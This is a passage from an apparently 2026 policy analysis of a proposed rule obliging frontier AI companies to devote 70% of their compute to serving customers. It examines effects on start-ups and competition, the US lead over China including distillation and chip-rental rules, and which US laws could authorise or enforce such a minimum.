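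Power probes avoid most of this intrusion because they do not read the text, but they cannot show that a customer received it. A regulator could partly check this using only totals, by comparing the number of tokens a company says it sold with the number its largest customers say they bought. For small customers and free users, auditors would probably have to read some real conversations or take the company's word for part of the customer share.

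## Effects on competition between companies and with China

Even if inspectors could measure every company's compute perfectly, a 70% minimum would burden some companies much more than others. No government has tried such a rule, so the evidence about its effects on prices, market shares and new companies is limited to economic reasoning, arithmetic and comparison with how AI companies already treat customers and rivals.

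### Three companies under one minimum

This example uses three invented companies with 100 units of compute each. One has a large customer business, one mostly does research, and one is a start-up with no product yet. Research again includes all internal use.

| Company | Serving customers before | Research before | Research under the 70% minimum | Cut in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established seller | 65 | 35 | 30 | 14% |
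| Research-heavy company | 30 | 70 | 30 | 57% |
| Start-up | 0 | 100 | 30 | 70% |

Before the rule, the start-up does nearly three times as much research as the established seller, but afterwards they do the same amount. The start-up needs that extra research because it has no good model to sell yet.

The table also understates the effect on the start-up, which has no customers to serve with its other 70 units. If the minimum applies to every chip, the start-up would break the law unless it gave away enough service to meet the minimum. If the minimum applies only to chips in use, a company may do three units of research for every seven units of customer service. With no customers, the start-up could then do no research. If the research-heavy company's customers wanted no more than 30 units, it could use only about 13 for research, a cut of 82%.

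Companies would therefore need customers to be allowed to do research. A company with a popular product would gain them through its normal business, while a start-up would have to serve people at a loss to get them.

This market is already hard to enter. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy proposal published by Vanderbilt University, lists scarce training data, access to specialised chips and high fixed costs as barriers. It also cites estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic had 40% and Google 21%. The leader can therefore lose its position quickly. A challenger that had to use most of its chips to serve customers would have found it harder to build the models that attracted them.

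Slower research could also keep each leading company ahead for longer. Ramzanali and Rajan describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which companies take turns leading and each can charge monopoly prices for a few months after a major release. If the next major release takes longer, the high prices last longer too.

### Exempting small companies

A government could protect start-ups by applying the requirement only to companies above a certain size. The companies just below that size would then catch up with the leaders.

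Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of compute and uses 600 for research, three times as much as an exempt follower that uses all of its 200 units for research. Under a 70% minimum for serving customers, the leader may use only 300 units for research, 1.5 times the follower's total. If the leader must also spend 25% of its compute on published safety research, it has 50 units left for capability research, a quarter of the follower's total.

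If followers caught up with the leading companies, customers could choose between more companies with similar models. This would be good for competition but might be bad for safety. Calero notes that limits on individual companies can restrain only the leaders and let followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. If six companies can build a dangerous model instead of two, a thief has more targets and a regulator has more companies to inspect. To avoid this, the government would have to bring followers under the rule before they caught up.

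The exemption also needs careful design. Suppose it covers every company with fewer than 100 units. A company with 99 units can use them all for research, but a company with 101 can use only about 30. To use 99 units for research again, it would have to grow to 330. Many companies would prefer to stay just below the limit.

A better design would exempt the first 50 units at every company. The start-up with 100 units could then use 65 for research, though it would still need customers for the other 35. The leader with 1,000 units could use 335. Calero's proposed tax spares small companies in a similar way. A cap on the amount of research compute, rather than on its share of the total, would spare small companies without an exemption and without requiring them to find customers.

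### Letting companies trade

The rule could also let companies trade their obligations. If a company uses 80 of its 100 units for customers, the 70% rule would permit about 34 units of research. It uses only 20 for research, so it could sell a start-up the right to use the other 14.

The companies selling the rights to train new models would be those with many customers. They might charge a high price or refuse to sell, because the buyer could develop a better model and compete with them. The government could avoid this by auctioning the rights itself or reserving some for newcomers.

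Calero thinks trading suits carbon emissions better than AI research. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, but a unit of compute is more dangerous at the company with the strongest model than at a small start-up. The company with the strongest model may also be willing to pay the most. If it bought the rights that others were not using, the industry's average would stay at 70% while research increased where it was most dangerous. A government could prevent this by letting only smaller companies buy these rights.

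### Splitting and merging companies

A size exemption gives companies a reason to split. If the limit is 100 units, a company with 300 could divide itself into four companies with 75 each and claim that the rule covers none of them. Calero says any limit on individual companies would need a way to stop this or to count related companies together.

The US government wrote a rule in November 2026 to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, however many subsidiaries lie between them. The rule also adds together the capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or work. A customer minimum could use the same two tests to count a company's domestic and foreign subsidiaries.

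Partnerships are harder to classify than subsidiaries. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested billions in Anthropic. If any investment linked two companies, a regulator would have to count Google's chips together with Anthropic's. If only control linked them, an AI company could avoid the requirement by paying an independent laboratory to run its experiments. To prevent this, the regulator would need to count research that a company pays for, as well as research on chips it controls.

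Companies could also avoid the rule by merging. The research-heavy company in the table uses 30 units to serve customers and 70 for research. If it bought a business that used about 133 units to serve customers, it would comply without giving up any research. Total research would not fall, and the market would have one fewer company. To prevent this, a regulator could count only the service a company provides with its own models, or ignore newly bought customers for a year or two.

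### Counting the chips of Google, Microsoft and Meta

A large technology group's starting share depends on which of its chips the regulator counts. A group with 1,000 units might rent 500 to other firms, use 300 to recommend videos and choose advertisements, and give 200 to its AI laboratory. The laboratory might use 60 for customers and 140 for research.

If the regulator counts only the laboratory, its customer share is 30%, and research has to fall from 140 units to 60, a cut of 57%. If the regulator also counts the rented chips as customer service, the share is 80% and nothing has to change. An independent company with an identical laboratory would still face the 57% cut. Counting the whole group would therefore give big technology companies a large advantage over independent ones.

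The fairest method is probably to count only the chips that develop or run the group's general AI models. The regulator would have to check that no research was hidden among the excluded chips. The November rule on rented chips raises the same difficulty, because it exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest things but do not generate them. ChinaTalk warned that this exemption could become a large loophole, depending on how officials interpret and verify it.

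Even when a regulator counts only general models, a big platform can easily increase the computing it reports as serving customers. Google shows AI-written summaries above its search results, and Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Either company could generate more answers that users never asked for and count the computing used. Start-ups have too few users to do this on the same scale. The regulator could reduce this advantage by counting only answers that people request.

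### Prices and rivals that only sell inference

Once companies had met all the demand at existing prices, they would have to cut prices to attract more. They might even sell below cost, because serving customers would earn them the right to do research. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, and each hour of research the rule permits is worth $3.50 more to the company than it costs. Seven hours spent serving customers would permit three hours of research, for a net gain of $10.50, or $1.50 for each hour spent serving customers. The company could therefore charge customers $1.50 an hour, half its cost, and still break even.

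Rivals that only sell inference have no research to make up for selling at a loss, so they would have to charge at least $3 an hour. They often run *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and could lose customers who would accept either those or a covered company's models. They might get cheaper chips if the covered companies gave up some of their leases, but not necessarily cheap enough to compete.

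Normally, a company that drives out its rivals can then raise prices by selling less. A customer minimum makes this less attractive, because a company that sells less service must also do less research. Prices could therefore stay low even with few sellers. The risk of higher prices is greater after the rule ends, because the rivals that might have replaced the surviving companies would be gone.

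Companies that build products on these models would benefit from lower prices and higher limits. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, about half the start-ups in two recent groups at Y Combinator, a programme that funds new companies, were building AI applications. But the AI companies also sell their own applications, and customers who use those count towards the minimum. An AI company with spare capacity could use it to offer a very cheap programming tool and take customers from independent tools that run on its model.

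Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that companies keeping their best models for their own products may become common even without a customer minimum. Selling access to a model becomes less profitable when several companies have similar ones, so a company with a small lead might do better by not selling access to its best model. OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected the idea in July 2026, saying he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands". Withholding models would also cost companies much of their revenue from selling access.

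A company could meet a required minimum share of compute for customers by using 70% of its compute for its own chatbot and programming tool, and still refuse to sell its best model to any other developer.

### Serving customers on equal terms

To address this problem, Ramzanali and Rajan propose a separate rule they call *neutrality*. A company that sells access to its model would have to give similar customers similar prices, speed, reliability and access. It would also have to treat its own applications, and those of firms it has invested in, the same as everyone else's. The idea comes from net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some websites over others.

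Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up with a popular AI programming tool. By April 2025 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, and its default model was based on Claude. In early May, news reports said OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Some users left for competing tools. Anthropic was selling a competing tool, Claude Code.

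Anthropic said it was saving capacity for customers who would stay with it. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, added that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The sale to OpenAI never went through. A customer minimum would weaken the capacity argument, since Anthropic would have more capacity for customers, but it would still let Anthropic choose its customers.

The proposed law would also bar a company from favouring its own affiliates when computing power is scarce. Companies could offer different levels of service at different prices if the differences were reasonable. They could refuse to serve organisations controlled by foreign adversaries, and could act against fraud and security threats.

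The two rules could work together, with the minimum setting how much computing power customers get and neutrality limiting how a company divides it among them. Neutrality would also affect how companies reach the minimum. A company short of customers might offer one large buyer a huge discount, but under neutrality it might have to offer similar buyers the same deal, so it would be more likely to cut prices for everyone.

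Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but that would depend on whether a court found that a firm about to join Anthropic's main competitor was "similarly situated" to other customers. An AI company could also have a good reason to refuse a competitor, which might use the model's answers to train its own models. The sample law does not say whether a company may refuse access for this reason.

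### Whether the United States would lose its lead

If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese companies would catch up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei's argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at only six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

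Estimates of the American lead are fairly similar. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months. 80,000 Hours says the best Chinese models match what American models could do six and a half months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap might grow to nine months, as Chinese companies lost access to chips and American companies made their models harder to copy.

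However, these figures do not show how long the lead would last if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that Chinese companies develop themselves from those they get from the United States through smuggled chips, stolen secrets, purchased training environments and help from American models. If American progress slowed, some of what Chinese companies get from the United States would slow too.

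ChinaTalk compares the way Chinese companies follow American work to *drafting* in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. It estimates that without drafting, Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

For the same reason, the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. If the current US lead is about six months, Chinese companies would advance at roughly half their usual speed during that year.

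The table applies this idea to the customer minimum. It assumes a six-month lead and Gan's square-root relationship between research compute and research speed. The company with 100 units of compute, 60 of them in research, represents all American companies.

| American rule | China keeps its present speed | Three-quarters of its speed | Half its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 months to catch up | 8 months | 12 months |
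| Both minimums, research cut from 60 to 10 | 10 months | 18 months | Over 5 years |
| 70% minimum only, research cut from 60 to 30 | 20 months | Over 11 years | Never |

The first column is too pessimistic if Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress, because they would have less to copy as they got closer. The last column is probably too optimistic for the first months, when Chinese companies would still be well behind and could keep copying. American companies look unlikely to lose their lead within a year under the 70% minimum alone, but they might under the two minimums together if Chinese companies could maintain their present speed.

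ChinaTalk similarly expects limits on compute in general to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, partly because halving a company's compute does not halve its progress.

The United States also starts with roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. If companies in both countries used 60% of it for research, American companies would have 16 times as much research compute. Requiring American companies to use at least 70% for serving customers would reduce this to eight times. Adding the published safety share would leave them with only about 1.3 times as much compute for capability research. These national totals include many chips that leading AI companies do not use, but they show how much more the full proposal would reduce the American lead than the 70% minimum alone.

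The safety share might also help Chinese companies directly, because they could read the published research. The AI Futures Project recognises a similar drawback when it advises against publishing all American AI research without an international agreement. It adds that the drawback matters less if Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

The group answers the whole objection by saying that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The companies could move their chips back to research quickly, but they would then have to train a new model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a training run takes. The government would therefore need to loosen the rule while the United States was still several months ahead.

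Qian points out that hardly anyone says how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told Qian that they wanted the United States to get further ahead before it slowed down, but had no clear figure in mind. Without one, they can make the same argument against slowing down however large the lead becomes. A law could avoid this by setting a figure in advance. For example, the minimum could stay at 70% while independent tests showed a lead of more than four months, and fall if the lead dropped below that.

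China might also slow down, though there is no evidence yet that an American slowdown would persuade it to. The AI Futures Project thinks China's government may want safer development for its own reasons, and that experience with an American rule would help the two countries write a joint one.

### Copying and stealing American models

Chinese companies follow American ones partly through *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and other records, described in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industry with government encouragement. Chinese firms were developing software to automate it, and specialist workers were preparing the training material. Distillation is not illegal, though in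 July 2026 the US Treasury secretary threatened to sanction firms that do it secretly and on an industrial scale.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation can make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a company match a stronger model with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

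Epoch draws on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model and tested them on mathematics and difficult science questions. R1 scored 97% in mathematics and 72% in science. A large copy scored 94% and 62%, and the smallest scored 84% and 34%. The copies retained much more of R1's mathematical ability than of its broad scientific knowledge. Epoch also notes that a company still needs its own reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

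Ideas spread in other ways too. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But American companies can also copy Chinese ideas, especially when Chinese companies publish their models.

Epoch concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot keep up with the leaders. But if a customer minimum halved the American companies' research compute, a tenfold advantage would become fivefold, and distillation might be enough to make up the difference. Distillation only helps a company catch up, however. To get ahead, it has to make its own discoveries, and Epoch doubts that companies with less compute can do this faster than the leaders.

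The customer minimum is particularly weak here because it increases the supply of outputs that other companies can copy. Lower prices, higher usage limits and perhaps looser checks on buyers would make it easier to collect millions of answers. According to Epoch, MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion can be enough to distil a model like R1.

Delaying the release of new models would probably preserve or even extend the American lead, according to ChinaTalk, because Chinese companies would have older models to learn from. The customer minimum also makes new models arrive later, but it encourages companies to sell them widely as soon as they are ready. A regulator could refuse to count customers who were probably distilling the model towards the minimum, so that companies would gain nothing by tolerating distillation.

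The proposed ban would stop American companies from buying AI-generated data from anyone. It would not apply to companies elsewhere, so Chinese companies could continue to train on Claude's answers.

Theft threatens America's lead over China whether or not American companies slow down. The AI Futures Project says their security is far from good enough to stop a determined government. If the companies race to build a superhuman model, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slow down and improve their security, they might have a larger lead when such models arrive, but the customer minimum does not require them to improve it. Serving more customers could make theft easier if a company had to put copies of its model in more data centres.

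The requirement would also affect commercial competition for users. Most leading Chinese companies let people download their best models for free, and these models are popular in the United States too. Cheaper American service would compete with them directly. But if American models improved more slowly, Chinese models could become good enough for more customers. According to ChinaTalk, American companies would lose some revenue under a slowdown, but it would not necessarily go to Chinese companies.

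### The November rule on rented chips

The American lead also depends on how many chips China can get. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives a Chinese company access to more than a small cluster, equal to about 760 H100s.

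ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reported a somewhat higher estimate from IFP, that rented chips would reach a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

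In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of this rented computing power that the rule blocks would delay the growth of China's advanced computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, and blocking half would delay it by over five months. That could offset much of the lead American companies would lose under a customer minimum. Chinese models would probably be delayed less than China's computing power, because Chinese companies could still copy American work.

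The rule may also stop much less than half. Officials will decide each licence individually and have not said what they will consider. Chinese companies have already used intermediaries to get chips, and the exemption for recommendation systems may be easy to abuse. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to say its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, so companies may challenge its authority. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer chips, an early sign that the rule matters, though other companies are switching to Huawei chips.

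The rule did not cover data centres inside the United States when ChinaTalk described it, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expected the government to clarify this. The gap would matter much more under a customer minimum, because American AI companies might give up leases on chips they could no longer use for research. Unless the government closed the gap first, the owners could rent those chips to the American companies' Chinese competitors.

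## Legal power to impose the rule in the United States

The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips relies on export laws passed by Congress. No comparable federal law covers how an American company divides its own computing power. The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks the government could already require companies to slow down, "with essentially no further preparation", though it accepts that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. The only existing law it names is the Defense Production Act, which it mentions briefly as a way to limit the supply of compute.

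A reader of the AI Futures Project's paper commented that no existing law lets anyone impose the rule, and that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. The reader identifies the right statutes but is too pessimistic about some of the timing.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It originally let the President ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, and requisition property (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. Two other powers that could affect AI companies remain in the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders*.

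One is the power to put defence contracts first. Suppose the Pentagon orders 30 units' worth of AI service from the company with 100 units, which uses 60 for research. The company must serve the Pentagon before anyone else, but it could take the chips from its other customers and leave research untouched. The government would also have to pay for the service it ordered. To reach 70% in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have needed to provide additional service costing it about $3.3 billion. At the prices Anthropic charged, that service would have sold for more than $20 billion.

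The other power fits better because it lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to whatever extent seems necessary for the national defence. A data centre is a facility and running a model is a service, so these words could cover a 70% customer minimum. One objection is that Congress meant the power to make factories produce more, and the government would be using it to make data centres produce less. This objection is strong against a halt but weaker against a customer minimum, which makes a company supply more of something its customers are short of.

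A limit that Congress added in the early 1950s is a bigger obstacle. The President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. But the customer minimum directs chips to civilian customers, and its purpose is to keep those chips away from researchers. The government could reply that the limit mentions only materials, while the allocation power also covers services and facilities, but a court would have to decide whether that argument succeeds.

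The government has used the allocation power quickly before. On 18 March 2020 President Trump made the required findings for masks and ventilators and let the health secretary control their distribution. About three weeks later the federal disaster agency, FEMA, restricted exports of masks and gloves to keep them for American use. Those orders directed scarce goods to people who needed them, which is much closer to the act's purpose than slowing research.

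The Commerce Department could try to issue an order within weeks, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* already sets out general procedures for allocating services and facilities. A new rule would be expected to take 12 to 24 months, because an agency must publish a draft, collect comments and answer them. The companies would sue over the order, and a judge could suspend it at the start of the case.

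The penalties are also weak. Anyone who deliberately breaks an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI company, so the government would have to rely on the threat of prison or on a court injunction.

Most of the act's powers are temporary and were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A draft funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) contained another extension. The final law, signed in September, funds the government until 11 December (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The act was apparently still in force in October, when Trump used it to support fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). It probably expires on 11 December too, unless Congress extends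 it again. When it lapsed in the autumn of 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*.

Congress may also narrow the act. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would restrict these powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate version by August. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit control of the civilian market to a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. That limit is still longer than the time the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone.

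### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block or regulate transactions after declaring a national emergency. But the threat must come largely from abroad, and the powers apply only to property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. An American company training a model on American chips doesn't obviously meet either condition. The government could point to the company's foreign shareholders or to the danger of Chinese theft, though neither has much to do with why the government wants less research.

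In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this act does not authorise tariffs. The reader emphasises the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive makes a decision of vast economic importance. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on that doctrine, while the other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute. Either approach would be a problem for a government that claimed the power to allocate computing under a law that never mentions such a power. The Defense Production Act is safer in this respect because it at least mentions allocation.

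Declaring a national emergency would not by itself let the President impose the rule, because a declaration only activates powers that Congress has already written into other laws. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because no statute allowed it.

Even so, an order can stay in force for a long time before the government finally loses in court. Trump imposed the first of these tariffs in February 2025 and a trade court ruled against them that May, but importers kept paying while the government appealed, until the Supreme Court ruled about a year after the tariffs began. An order to AI companies might last as long. The AI Futures Project's claim about "today" is therefore plausible if it means an order that companies might have to obey for a while, but much harder to defend if it means lawful power.

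### A new act of Congress

Congress could impose the minimum through its power to regulate commerce between states. A statute could define external inference, set the percentage, fund inspectors, and establish penalties large enough to deter violations. Companies might still demand compensation or challenge particular provisions, but they could no longer argue that the executive branch was acting without authority from Congress.

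The reader who expects four to six years points out that Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron accounting scandal, and about 15 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial collapse. A regulator then has to hire staff and write rules. Another reader replies that bills have become law within days in emergencies, such as after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the pandemic.

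The fastest of those laws mostly gave money or powers to existing parts of government. Congress authorised military force a week after the 2001 attacks. But within ten weeks of the attacks it had created the Transportation Security Administration, a new agency for screening air passengers, so creating a new regulator need not take years. Congress could put the 70% figure in the statute and allow temporary rules before public comment. It would probably do this only after a disaster, and the President would have to sign the bill.

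Without a disaster, supporters would need to attach the rule to a bill that was likely to pass anyway. The obvious choice is the annual defence bill, which Congress has enacted 65 years in a row. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that the bill had stalled in the Senate by late October 2026, and that AI and semiconductors were among the likely subjects of negotiation. Congress also had to deal with government funding and several other expiring programmes by 11 December.

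### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks put forward through the defence bill, is the closest thing to a customer minimum that Congress has considered. Before exporting advanced AI chips to China or other countries under American arms embargoes, a seller would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and was not giving the foreign buyer better terms.

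The Senate passed this as part of its defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version in December. Nvidia had argued that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist. White House officials also opposed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of these chips, reportedly supported it.

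A customer minimum would be a bigger legal step than the GAIN AI Act. Chip sellers already needed export licences for China, so Congress would only have had to add a condition. AI companies need no licence to train a model, so Congress would have to create an entirely new duty. A customer minimum would also be harder to pass politically. The GAIN AI Act favoured American buyers over Chinese ones and had the support of two of the world's richest companies, but it still failed. A customer minimum would restrict American companies and mainly benefit ordinary users and small software firms.

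### State law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require leading AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. One of the paper's readers notes that California also requires companies to regularly summarise the risks from using their models internally, and that New York has made its Department of Financial Services responsible for oversight. Neither law lets officials decide how a company divides its compute, and no other state is known to give officials that power.

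A state could pass a new law, and California has the best chance of enforcing one because most of the leading companies have their headquarters there. The companies would argue that California was regulating data centres and customers in other states. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which were raised outside the state. But the pork law applied to meat sold in California, while a compute minimum would govern work done in Texas for customers in New York. The Trump administration also created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws at any time.

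States can probably act faster than the federal government. California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but after further changes it takes effect only in January 2027.

### Agreements between companies

Any company could legally adopt a 70% minimum by itself, but competitors that agreed to adopt one together would risk violating the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Their agreement would give customers more service, but it would also limit competition to develop better models. In 1969 the Justice Department brought a similar case, accusing the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

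Safety may not be a good defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Justice Department could promise not to sue AI companies, but customers or smaller rivals could still sue them for triple damages.

The Defense Production Act offers companies some protection from antitrust claims. It allows them to make *voluntary agreements*, with the government's approval, that help provide for the national defence, and gives them a legal defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Neenan and Nicastro note that Congress has made the antitrust protection permanent, so it would survive a lapse in the rest of the act.

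In June 2026 Trump used this provision to let weapons manufacturers work together on shortages. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported that the arrangement had taken nine months to prepare. The official in charge said its purpose was to get advice from companies on "nasty issues in the supply chain", according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. During the pandemic, FEMA needed about five months to set up an agreement on medical supplies. AI companies might reach a similar agreement in that time if the administration wanted one. But the government would have to accept that slower research helps national defence, and a company could refuse to join.

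Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It does not commit the companies to prioritise serving customers over training new models, and it sets no share of compute for customers or research.

### Making companies admit auditors

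AI companies give METR access voluntarily, and one reader points out that those taking part in its Frontier Risk Report could remove findings or withdraw. The AI Futures Project accepts that an agency with power to compel audits may need an act of Congress.

Existing law lets the government demand a lot of information. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the act. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to require reports from companies training the largest models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could probably require companies to account for their compute in the same way. Putting inspectors permanently inside a company would go well beyond that precedent. The power to demand information also lapses whenever the act does.

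The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to file special reports, as it did in 2024 when it studied partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Such orders could produce one reliable set of figures, but not continuous monitoring. Securities law does not specifically require listed companies to publish how they divide their compute.

The government could require any company that sells AI models to federal agencies to admit auditors for the length of the contract, as a condition of the sale. This would need less new law than a general duty, but a company could avoid the requirement by not selling to the government.

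A statute would close that gap. Congress would probably have to let companies contest inspections before a judge or other neutral official, because the Supreme Court generally requires this for inspections without a warrant unless the industry is already closely regulated. Congress could create a right of access before agreeing on any percentage, so that auditors could start measuring how companies use their compute.
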